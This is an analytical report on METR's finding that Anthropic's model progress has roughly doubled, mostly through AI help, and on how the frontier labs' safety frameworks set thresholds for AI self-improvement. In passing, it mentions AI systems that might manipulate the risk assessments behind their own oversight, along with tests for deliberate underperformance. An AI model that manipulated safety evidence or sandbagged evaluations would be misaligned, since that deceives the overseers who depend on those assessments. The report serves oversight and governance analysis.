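If AI is helping to build better AI, models should be improving faster than they used to. Researchers can measure the pace of progress directly, without having to estimate how much a skill or an extra thousand agents helps a lab. But progress can also speed up for other reasons, such as more staff, more chips or a new training method.

The most detailed measurement so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which came out on 5 November 2026.

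### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of roughly two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

METR also got benchmark scores for unreleased models and the date each model became available to most employees. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that these dates matter because a lab can use a model for its own research long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

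METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which removed most of METR's best evidence. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the question.

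Other facts also affect how far to trust the result. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. But its staff don't seem to have been looking for a dramatic result, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, remarks that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

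### About twice the earlier pace

METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Steady progress on such an index is a straight line, and the line's slope is the pace. If a lab gained 10 units a year before October 2025 and has gained 19 a year since, its pace is 1.9 times what it was.

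| What METR estimated | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on its own index | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The interval in the first row accounts for noise in the scores but not for possible errors in the analysis. The second row shows how much the result depends on the analysis. At 1.1, progress would have hardly sped up, while at 2.9, Anthropic would be making nearly three years of its earlier progress every year.

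METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier figures may have understated its progress, in which case the recent rise looks steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison with those developers misleading. The first would be a reason to trust 1.4 more than 1.9, and the second would be a reason to trust 1.9 more.

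Mowshowitz notes that including the newest unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had given with an earlier model, to about 1.9. The unreleased models also make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate, though one could still argue this from public models alone.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up research but put the speedup at less than a factor of two. Brinsa recounts that the private version was less definite. METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, which is better described as "roughly two" than "less than two". The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two.

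### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR's guess is that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. This is a share of the speed-up and not of all progress. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, the extra 1 would split into roughly 0.8 from AI and 0.2 from everything else, and Anthropic without AI's help would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. (Causes can reinforce one another, so they don't really divide this neatly.)

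METR thinks other factors influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025, so the share was probably lower then. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Most of its reasons for crediting AI are redacted, so readers have to trust its judgment on the cause more than on the size of the speed-up.

Anthropic's researchers did not all give the same explanation. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) reports that METR quotes eleven of them, two of whom mention hiring, one as the biggest factor. Another favours an explanation that doesn't involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this check midway. Shifting chips towards capabilities could also speed up progress without help from AI.

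METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". If METR is right about the 80 per cent figure, AI has nearly doubled the pace at one lab while people still did or directed the most important work.

It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This is significant if correct, because a shortage of chips for experiments is one of the main reasons to expect the feedback loop to stall. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

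### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers would have to work about ten times faster for the whole lab to progress twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

The calculation starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Its percentage growth rate is roughly the sum of theirs. Suppose each normally supplies half of the growth. For effective compute to grow twice as fast while training compute grows as before, algorithms have to supply 1.5 times the normal total instead of 0.5, so they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms normally supply two thirds of the growth, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra gives this range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to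 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Next, Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally to finding better algorithms, as in the equal-weight Cobb–Douglas formula. Research output is then proportional to the square root of labour, so doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.

This step depends heavily on the formula. The table gives answers to the same question under the alternatives discussed earlier, assuming experimental compute grows no faster than it otherwise would.

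| How labour and compute combine | Labour needed for algorithms to improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb–Douglas, equal weights (Cotra's choice) | 4 times | 6.3 times | 9 times |
| Cobb–Douglas, labour's weight one third | 8 times | 16 times | 27 times |
| Elasticity of substitution 0.71 | 5.2 times | 11 times | 22 times |
| Elasticity of substitution 0.5 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

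If labour and compute substituted for each other as poorly as assumed in the last row, no amount of AI help could have doubled the pace of algorithmic progress. So either they are better substitutes than that, or AI didn't cause the acceleration.

Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. A lab that progresses faster also uses up the easy ideas faster, so it needs still more labour to keep up the new pace. Suppose algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year and the return to research is 1, the value in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration. After six months at double speed, a lab's algorithms are 1.7 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, and staying at double speed takes 1.7 times as much research effort as at the start. With equal weights, that means three times as much labour, so the required uplift rises from fourfold to twelvefold.

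Cotra gives no formula but suggests that the uplift may now need to be about tenfold, and says that substantially more or less is plausible. Under the example's assumptions, the low estimate rises from four to about seven after three months of acceleration and twelve after six, while the high estimate rises from nine to 27 after three months. Ten is therefore a moderate figure if METR's doubling is right and mostly due to AI.

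The uplift refers to speed. Cotra compares it to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is different from having ten times as many people. Extra people duplicate one another's work, so Anthropic probably could not have gained this much by hiring.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. With METR's 1.4 for all developers instead of 2, algorithms need to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and the first two steps give an uplift of about 2.6 to 3.2. A small change in the measured pace can therefore determine whether AI looks like a very good assistant or has transformed the job.

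### What researchers report about themselves

Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times from internal models, surprisingly close to the calculated figure. Earlier reports were much lower. A post quoted in a LessWrong thread by wunan gives a median uplift of 2 times and a mean above 3 for heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and by March 2026 the median in Anthropic's survey was 4.

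People have badly misjudged how much AI speeds up their work before. In a METR trial from early 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since, so the slowdown probably no longer applies, but it is less clear that people have become better at judging their own speed.

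METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but the attempt failed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Their refusal is good evidence that AI helps, but it doesn't show how much. The developers who benefited most were presumably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured speed-up too small. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and they couldn't reliably measure the time spent on a task when a developer had several agents running at once.

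Because trials are so difficult, much of the evidence comes from surveys. In early 2026 METR asked 349 technical workers, most of them outside the big labs, how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful work they got done with it (value). The median gain was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question.

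Speed gain and value gain differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. If a researcher spends an hour making an interactive chart that would have taken ten hours by hand, the speed gain is tenfold. But the researcher would never have made the chart without AI, so the project may have gained very little. The calculation requires the value gain, and Anthropic's informal estimate of 12 is probably closer to the speed gain. If the ratio of value to speed were the same as in METR's survey, a 12-fold speed gain would mean a value gain of about 6 to 8 times.

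Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. METR also examined the seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both were overstating their gains. METR (2026) also criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, its framing and how finely its questions distinguished between answers.

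Self-reports are more useful for measuring the trend in uplift than its level. If Anthropic's staff always overestimated their uplift by the same factor, a rise from 2 to 12 in about a year would still be a sixfold increase. But the surveys had different respondents and perhaps different wording. And as AI gets faster at low-value tasks, the speedup may increasingly exceed the gain in value.

### What eight times as much code implies

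Code output is a less subjective starting point. At Anthropic, the average contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa, one of the METR researchers who introduced the time horizon, worked out what that increase would mean for research.

Kwa first assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that the new code is as good as the old, and that AI doesn't help with anything else. A Cobb–Douglas formula then gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

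This depends surprisingly little on how well code can substitute for other work. If more code is of little use without more thinking, researchers will spend less time coding as it gets faster. Producing eight times the code in less time then means that AI has sped up coding more than eightfold, and the hours saved go into other work. If code is a good substitute for other work, researchers will spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough to explain the extra code.

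| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17 per cent | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50 per cent | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83 per cent | 2.91 |

The weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as before. In the 2025 trial, developers using AI wrote more lines per task, with a central estimate of 1.83 times as many. If the same is true at Anthropic, the real increase in code is about 4.4 times, and the uplift is about 2 after allowing for AI helping less with high-stakes code. Some of the remaining code may also be barely useful, like a METR colleague's tool for drawing the dependencies between tasks in a project. One reader of the Kwa analysis similarly complained that AI lets people test product ideas faster without making good ones more common.

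Kwa's central guess is 2.5, which counts only the effect of coding agents. Any AI help with other work would raise it. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, for instance, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

This is far below Cotra's ten, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Kwa estimates that an uplift of about 3.5 is enough to double the pace of research and development. Cotra's figure is for doubling overall progress, part of which comes from training compute, and it also allows for the easy ideas running out. Kwa's figure is for the second quarter of 2026 and Cotra's is for October, and code per person had already risen from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 8 times in the second quarter.

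Still, the gap is hard to close completely. If we apply Cotra's first two steps in reverse, an uplift of 2.5 makes algorithms improve about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. This is close to METR's estimate with all developers included, but well below 2. For both Kwa and METR's central estimate to be right, the uplift must have grown very quickly over the summer, AI must help a great deal with work other than coding, or something besides AI must explain more of the acceleration than METR thinks.

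### Other explanations for the steeper line

The most serious alternative explanation is a change in training methods. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that the pace of improvement in OpenAI's models also roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI introduced reasoning models at that time, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's pace did not change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

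If AI assistance were the main cause, one might expect OpenAI, which also uses agents heavily, to have sped up a second time, but according to nostalgebraist, each company has had only one doubling. The explanation also fits METR's lower estimate for all developers, because OpenAI's faster progress would already be part of the earlier trend.

METR agrees that factors other than AI influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but disagrees about what has sustained the faster pace since. Both explanations could be right if a new method provided the first burst of progress and AI assistance took over as the method's easy gains ran out. But OpenAI's experience shows that a doubling can happen without AI researchers, so the size of the change can't by itself identify the cause. Deciding between the explanations would require knowing how quickly the gains from reinforcement learning were fading at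 Anthropic, and any such evidence has presumably been redacted.

Another possibility, raised in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, is that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually large and used more computing power than the trend would predict. If so, later models might return to a slower pace. METR's finding about training compute is evidence against this being the full explanation. But dprkay found that a one-time jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits METR's graph quite well. On that reading, progress has still accelerated, but by less than METR's central estimate.

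Developers can also tune models to the benchmarks in an index. If Anthropic always did this to the same extent, its scores would be too high but the slope wouldn't change, so the slope would be too steep only if tuning had increased since October 2025. METR also warns that the strongest models are close to the maximum score on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes it harder to tell how much better one model is than another.

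The index also mostly covers tasks with clear answers, a limitation that better benchmarks of the same kind wouldn't fix. These tasks are the easiest to improve by reinforcement learning, so progress on them may have doubled while progress on choosing research questions changed much less. The trend in time horizons agrees with METR's estimate, since the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to 3.6. But time horizons are measured on the same kind of task, and the baseline goes back to 2019, so part of the change could predate October 2025.

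Revenue reflects a wider range of work, because customers pay for whatever they find useful. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in 2026. The total sped up as Anthropic, which had been growing about 10-fold a year, became a larger part of it, while OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold. Neither company had to grow faster than before for this to happen. Capability trends that follow whichever lab is in the lead can mislead in the same way.

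The evidence makes it likely that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has sped up, and quite likely that AI is a substantial cause. It gives much weaker support to the claim that the pace has doubled mostly because of AI, or to any claim about the whole industry.

### A faster pace and a rising pace

If METR is right in every respect, Anthropic is progressing twice as fast, mostly because of AI, but we still wouldn't know whether its pace will double again. The next table compares a lab whose pace rises from 10 index units a year to 20 and stays there with one whose pace reaches 20 and keeps doubling every year.

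| Time after the pace reaches 20 | Units gained at a constant pace | Units gained at a rising pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5 | 5.5 |
| 6 months | 10 | 12 |
| 1 year | 20 | 29 |
| 2 years | 40 | 87 |

After three months the difference is half a unit, which no one could detect on METR's graph, where dprkay found gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 units between pairs of models that seem to be versions of the same model. After two years the difference would be obvious. The data on Anthropic's faster progress cover about one year and only a few models, and dprkay thinks they could hide a gradual rise, from about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 to about 2 times by the autumn.

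Cotra's point about easy ideas also implies that a speedup could fade. Suppose AI makes researchers four times as fast but never becomes more useful to them after that. With equal weights, research effort doubles, and at first algorithms improve twice as fast. But the lab then uses up ideas faster. With the same values as before (efficiency that normally triples each year and a return to research of 1), the pace of algorithmic progress falls to 1.4 times normal after six months and 1.2 times after a year. The lab stays ahead of where it would have been, but its pace returns almost to normal. Keeping the pace at double therefore requires AI to become steadily more useful to researchers, and a rising pace requires its usefulness to grow even faster.

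Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, goes through the feedback loop link by link to see what METR's findings imply for it:

- *A more capable model adds research labour.* This link now looks much stronger than Davidson had thought, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour.
- *More labour adds research effort.* Progress doubled without an acceleration in the growth of computing power, which rules out the strictest bottlenecks. A shortage of chips could still hold progress back later, and some algorithms may work only in larger training runs.
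- *More effort makes the next model more capable.* Davidson raises this estimate only slightly, on the grounds that some recent progress, such as that from reinforcement learning, came more easily than expected.

Davidson concludes that the findings are a strong reason to expect AI to take over AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards, which "could go either way". This distinction seems right, because stronger evidence that AI caused the doubling is also evidence of a stronger first link, but it does little to help predict whether the second will hold when labour has grown another tenfold.

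Cotra's tenfold uplift doesn't show that the loop sustains itself either. Meeting Cunningham and colleagues' 15 per cent threshold would have required research effort to rise about tenfold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, but if labour and experimental compute matter equally, ten times the labour raises it only about 3.2 times. That is an average over a long period, and the newest models may well be adding more.

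Several kinds of data could separate a one-time change from continuing acceleration.

| What to measure | After a one-time change | If AI keeps speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the index over the next few models | Stays the same or falls back | Keeps getting steeper |
| Researcher uplift, with the same questions each time | Levels off | Grows faster than ideas get harder to find |
| Gains in algorithmic efficiency at a fixed amount of training compute | Return towards the old rate | Speed up with each new model |
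| Progress at OpenAI, which had its doubling in 2024 | No second change | A second acceleration as its agents improve |

The first row needs harder benchmarks, because models are nearing the maximum scores on current ones. It also needs unreleased models and the dates when staff began using them, or the results will arrive months late. For the second row, METR recommends asking managers or productivity specialists about the value of their colleagues' work, because they may judge it more accurately than people judge their own. The third would be the most direct test, because it excludes growth in training compute. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic but could not publish them. The fourth requires no access to Anthropic. Outsiders could start on it with public models, though they would miss whatever OpenAI has not released.

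## The thresholds AI companies have set for themselves

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier pace of progress, and on 10 November 2026 the company said it had reached that threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also defined levels at which AI speeds up or takes over AI research enough that the company has to take special precautions.

A threshold can test an ability (what a system could do if someone used it) or an effect (what has happened to researchers' output or the pace of progress). The table paraphrases the conditions in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (in force since 8 July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026 version).

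| Threshold | Condition | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Ability |
| Anthropic, acceleration | AI progress is, or will be, twice as fast as before, plausibly because AI does much of the research | Effect, observed or expected |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good engineer as an assistant | Effect on researchers |
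| OpenAI, Critical | AI research is fully automated: the model is a superhuman research scientist, or progress is five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Ability or effect |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | People have used the model to speed up AI progress substantially | Effect |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost | Ability |

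None of these conditions requires superintelligence. The closest is OpenAI's superhuman research scientist, which could still know nothing about law or medicine.

### What Anthropic means by "twice as fast"

Anthropic gives the example of a lab that, in a normal year, triples its training compute and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At twice the pace, the lab would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace of progress.

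The pace of progress has to be double each of two baselines. The first is the rate Anthropic would expect now if AI contributed little to research. The second is the fastest rate it sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much. Here are three invented labs, with progress measured in index units per year.

| Lab | Fastest earlier rate | Expected rate without AI | Actual rate | Twice both baselines? |
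|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas are running out | 10 | 6 | 14 | No, only 1.4 times the earlier rate |
| Staff and chips have grown faster | 10 | 12 | 21 | No, only 1.75 times the expected rate |
| Nothing else has changed | 10 | 10 | 20 | Yes |

Under Anthropic's threshold, it only has to be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, but the trend also has to look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The requirement about the trend makes this threshold the closest of the six to the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration. Anthropic writes that the threshold is "intended to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement".

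Anthropic also admits that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice, and has revised it repeatedly. The company added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025, the lower being the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, with a threshold that referred to compressing two years of progress. It clarified that wording in April because readers had found it unclear, and revised the threshold again in July.

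The July revision excludes cases where AI greatly speeds up progress, but only enough to offset a slowdown from other causes. This makes sense because the overall pace would not have increased, although tightening a threshold four months before reaching it may look convenient.

### The statement of 10 November

Anthropic made its announcement in a document for investors, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), nine days before its shares began trading. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the three versions of the relevant paragraph:

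- **26 October:** Anthropic warns that it may not notice a significant acceleration until after it has happened.
- **2 November:** It adds that this has already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- **10 November:** It says it has met the threshold. It also drops a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. The day before, it had published documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 saying, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the documentation is about a single model, while the decision is about where the company's research is heading. Mythos 5.2 also does not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, so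 the company met the threshold because its research has sped up.

If Anthropic applied its whole definition, it must also think that progress will probably keep accelerating. That is a much stronger claim than METR's estimate that the pace had roughly doubled, and outsiders can't check it. As Zinner points out, Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when, and METR could not publish the company's forecasts for those models.

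It makes sense for a company to base a threshold on the progress it expects. By the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind it is months old, so a company that waits for the trend takes its precautions late. But a forecast can be too high or too low, and it is harder to dispute than a measurement.

### What Anthropic has to do now

Reaching the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. It does have plans for this level, some of which it started before reaching it:

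- Carry out ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers.
- Keep records of all critical AI development, and have AI search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems.
- Test Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by studying the model's internal workings.
- Get better at finding ways around Claude's safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug-bounty programmes combined.
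- Report publicly on this work, subject to review by at least one outside expert.

Anthropic recommends a much higher standard for the whole industry. A developer should be able to make a strong argument that stolen models would not help even a state-backed team cause a catastrophe, that its models would not help malicious insiders, including the chief executive, cause one, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves. It should also be suspicious of its own evidence, because by then AI systems may do much of the research behind the risk assessment and be able to manipulate it.

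Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting this standard alone. Until February 2026, its policy was to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if one developer paused and less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe.

The policy commits Anthropic to delaying development in two cases, both of which depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a model past the threshold, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. Such evidence is unlikely while OpenAI's best model is roughly level with Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic will also delay if every competitor with a model past the threshold has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. In other cases, it says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

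It is not entirely clear whether Anthropic must now get an outside review. It must do so when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one it has concluded is past the threshold. On 10 November the company said it had met the threshold, but it did not name a model that had. One could therefore argue that no model yet triggers the requirement, although Anthropic's plans for this level include an outside review. According to Zinner, the company says it is still "evaluating the implications".

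### Passing a threshold before anyone declares it

METR has reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports. The February 2026 report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR agreed with this conclusion but not with the argument for it. One of the argument's faults was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because it was supported by METR's own tests of the model and the lack of any public sign that Claude had automated a key field.

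By August, the overlooked possibility that METR identified in that report, a large acceleration before full automation, had become the important one. Anthropic's second report, which covered its models as of 15 July, rated the risk from automated research "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog's reading of the 186-page document, found the company noticeably less confident in that rating, because models had reached the top scores on its best tests of research tasks. Tests of ability were therefore of little use as the company neared its threshold, and it had to rely on signs of the models' effect on research.

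METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low. But METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by 15 July, when one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking it hadn't. Cotra, writing the day after METR published its findings, concluded that Anthropic had crossed it by then.

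If the crossing happened by mid-July, Anthropic declared it almost four months late. At twice the old pace, nearly eight months' worth of progress would have happened in that time. The November statement rests on expectations, so Anthropic still hasn't said whether the measured pace has doubled.

This could happen without anyone hiding anything, because estimates of the pace are far too imprecise to tell a factor of 1.97 from 2. The reporting schedule adds to the delay. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each can describe the company as it was up to 30 days earlier. A crossing on the day after that date might not appear in a regular report for about seven months. Anthropic has to publish sooner, within 30 days, if it determines that a model inside the company poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, but this requirement doesn't apply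 until it makes that determination.

A lower threshold would give earlier warning. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with milder precautions. If the threshold had been 1.5 times the old pace, for example, there would have been much less doubt by the autumn that Anthropic had passed it.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

A model reaches OpenAI's High level when its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The definition doesn't mention the pace of AI progress.

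OpenAI's Critical level is for recursive self-improvement, which the company equates with fully automated AI research. It gives two indicators. The leading indicator, which should appear first, is an agent that is a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement equivalent to the step from its reasoning model o1 to o3, made in four weeks.

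OpenAI's threshold of five times the normal pace is far higher than Anthropic's doubling. If a lab normally gains ninefold a year from efficiency and training compute combined, five times the pace would mean a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold, in a year. OpenAI has no level between High and this threshold, so a model that made progress two, three or four times as fast could still count only as High.

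At the High threshold, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before it deploys the model, and for self-improvement the emphasis is on security against theft. At Critical, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. It must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, which is the strictest consequence of any of the six thresholds. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, recommends which safeguards are needed.

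*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that nobody can tell where the line is. AI is already superhuman at some narrow research tasks, and OpenAI doesn't explain what more a "superhuman research scientist" has to do, or define the safeguards that would let development continue. The essay also notes that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological risks, hacking and deliberate underperformance, but none tested it for self-improvement. It proposes that independent bodies decide when a model has crossed a threshold. That would help most with a threshold as vague as this one, since the company that would have to halt also interprets the wording.

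OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach. In February it had placed GPT-5.3-Codex, which helped debug its own training, below High for self-improvement. OpenAI also reports a self-improvement index, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 per cent in July. High and Critical don't correspond to scores on this index, so the model wasn't necessarily 57.9 per cent of the way to either. The index rates the model itself, whereas High depends on how much the model helps its users.

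By that standard, OpenAI's newer models may well be near the High threshold. By August, researchers had on average the equivalent of about three agents each, working the same hours they did, but those agents often needed more help with a day's work than a good mid-career engineer would.

When OpenAI declares that a model has reached a threshold depends on how sure it has to be. In 2026, it announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for a new model's hacking skills, although it had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only as High. Under that standard, doubt is a reason for precautions. If OpenAI applied the same standard to self-improvement, it would probably declare High well before it could prove that a model gave each of its researchers the equivalent of an engineer.

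### Google DeepMind's acceleration and automation levels

Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies when a model has contributed to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". The level has no numerical cutoff, so the company has to decide whether, for example, 1.3 times the old pace is substantial. To reach the automation level, a model has to be able to take over the work of any team at Google that improves AI capabilities.

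Google DeepMind recommends protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it, at level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation, on a five-level scale from RAND, a research organisation. It recommends less protection for acceleration because it expects the speed-up to come from many models built into the company's working methods, and someone who steals one model doesn't get the rest.

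Google must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before Google releases the model or uses it internally for high-risk purposes. Development can continue without an accepted safety case.

These requirements leave a lot of room for judgment. Google DeepMind may decide that weaker security is adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. It says that level 4 makes sense only if the whole field adopts it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the framework an improvement on the previous version but finds that it still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

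Google has reported that Gemini 4 Argon reached neither level. To judge this, the company can use tests of the model and its own records of how much AI is speeding up its research. It explains that outsiders are unlikely to try harder than Google to use a model for AI research, though they might try harder to get dangerous help with weapons from one. The full assessment comes before a model's first release outside the company, but a model can speed up research long before then. Google DeepMind also runs checks during development and sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn it before a model reaches a level.

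### Which thresholds would apply in six cases

The differences are easiest to see with invented cases. In the table, "yes" means the case meets at least one of the company's conditions.

| Case | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow system doubles the pace of progress, which keeps rising | Yes (acceleration) | Probably High, not Critical | Yes (acceleration) |
| A full substitute for researchers exists, at human cost, but nobody uses it | Yes (substitution) | Arguably Critical | Yes (automation) |
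| The same unused substitute costs three times as much as people | Yes (substitution) | Arguably Critical | Probably not |
| AI doubles the pace once, and it then stays level | Probably not | Probably High | Yes (acceleration) |
| AI keeps the pace steady when it would otherwise have halved | No | Probably High | No |
| The pace hasn't changed, but the company expects AI to double it and keep raising it | Yes (acceleration) | No | No |

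The narrow system could be a program that only finds better training methods. It could not replace a researcher, so a company that tested only for that ability would miss it, even though its work improves every later model. It probably counts as High under OpenAI's framework, because Cotra estimates that a lab needs far more than one extra engineer per researcher to double its progress. It would be Critical only if progress reached five times its 2024 pace.

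The opposite case is a model that could replace the company's researchers but has not been put to work. Progress is no faster than before, so the model would not meet a threshold based on its effects, even though the company could use it to speed up research at any time. Someone who stole the model could do the same with enough chips, which is a good reason to protect it before anyone uses it. It is unclear how OpenAI would rate such a model, because a system that equals its researchers could automate all their work without being a superhuman scientist.

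This ability is hard to test, though. Anthropic's condition covers its entire research staff, and the only convincing way to show that a system can replace them may be to let it try. The company would then already be using the system as a substitute, and if the trial went well, progress might be speeding up by that point.

If AI doubles the pace of progress once and the pace then holds steady, Google DeepMind's threshold is met but Anthropic's probably isn't, because Anthropic also requires a trend towards further acceleration. A steady doubled pace and a rising one look almost the same at first, so after a few months of data the two companies could agree on how fast progress was and still disagree about whether to declare a threshold met.

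## Forecasters' milestones between automated research and superintelligence

OpenAI's Critical level, the highest of the companies' thresholds, is still far below superintelligence. Forecasters have divided the remaining progress into milestones, mainly to predict when AI will reach each one.

### Removing the people

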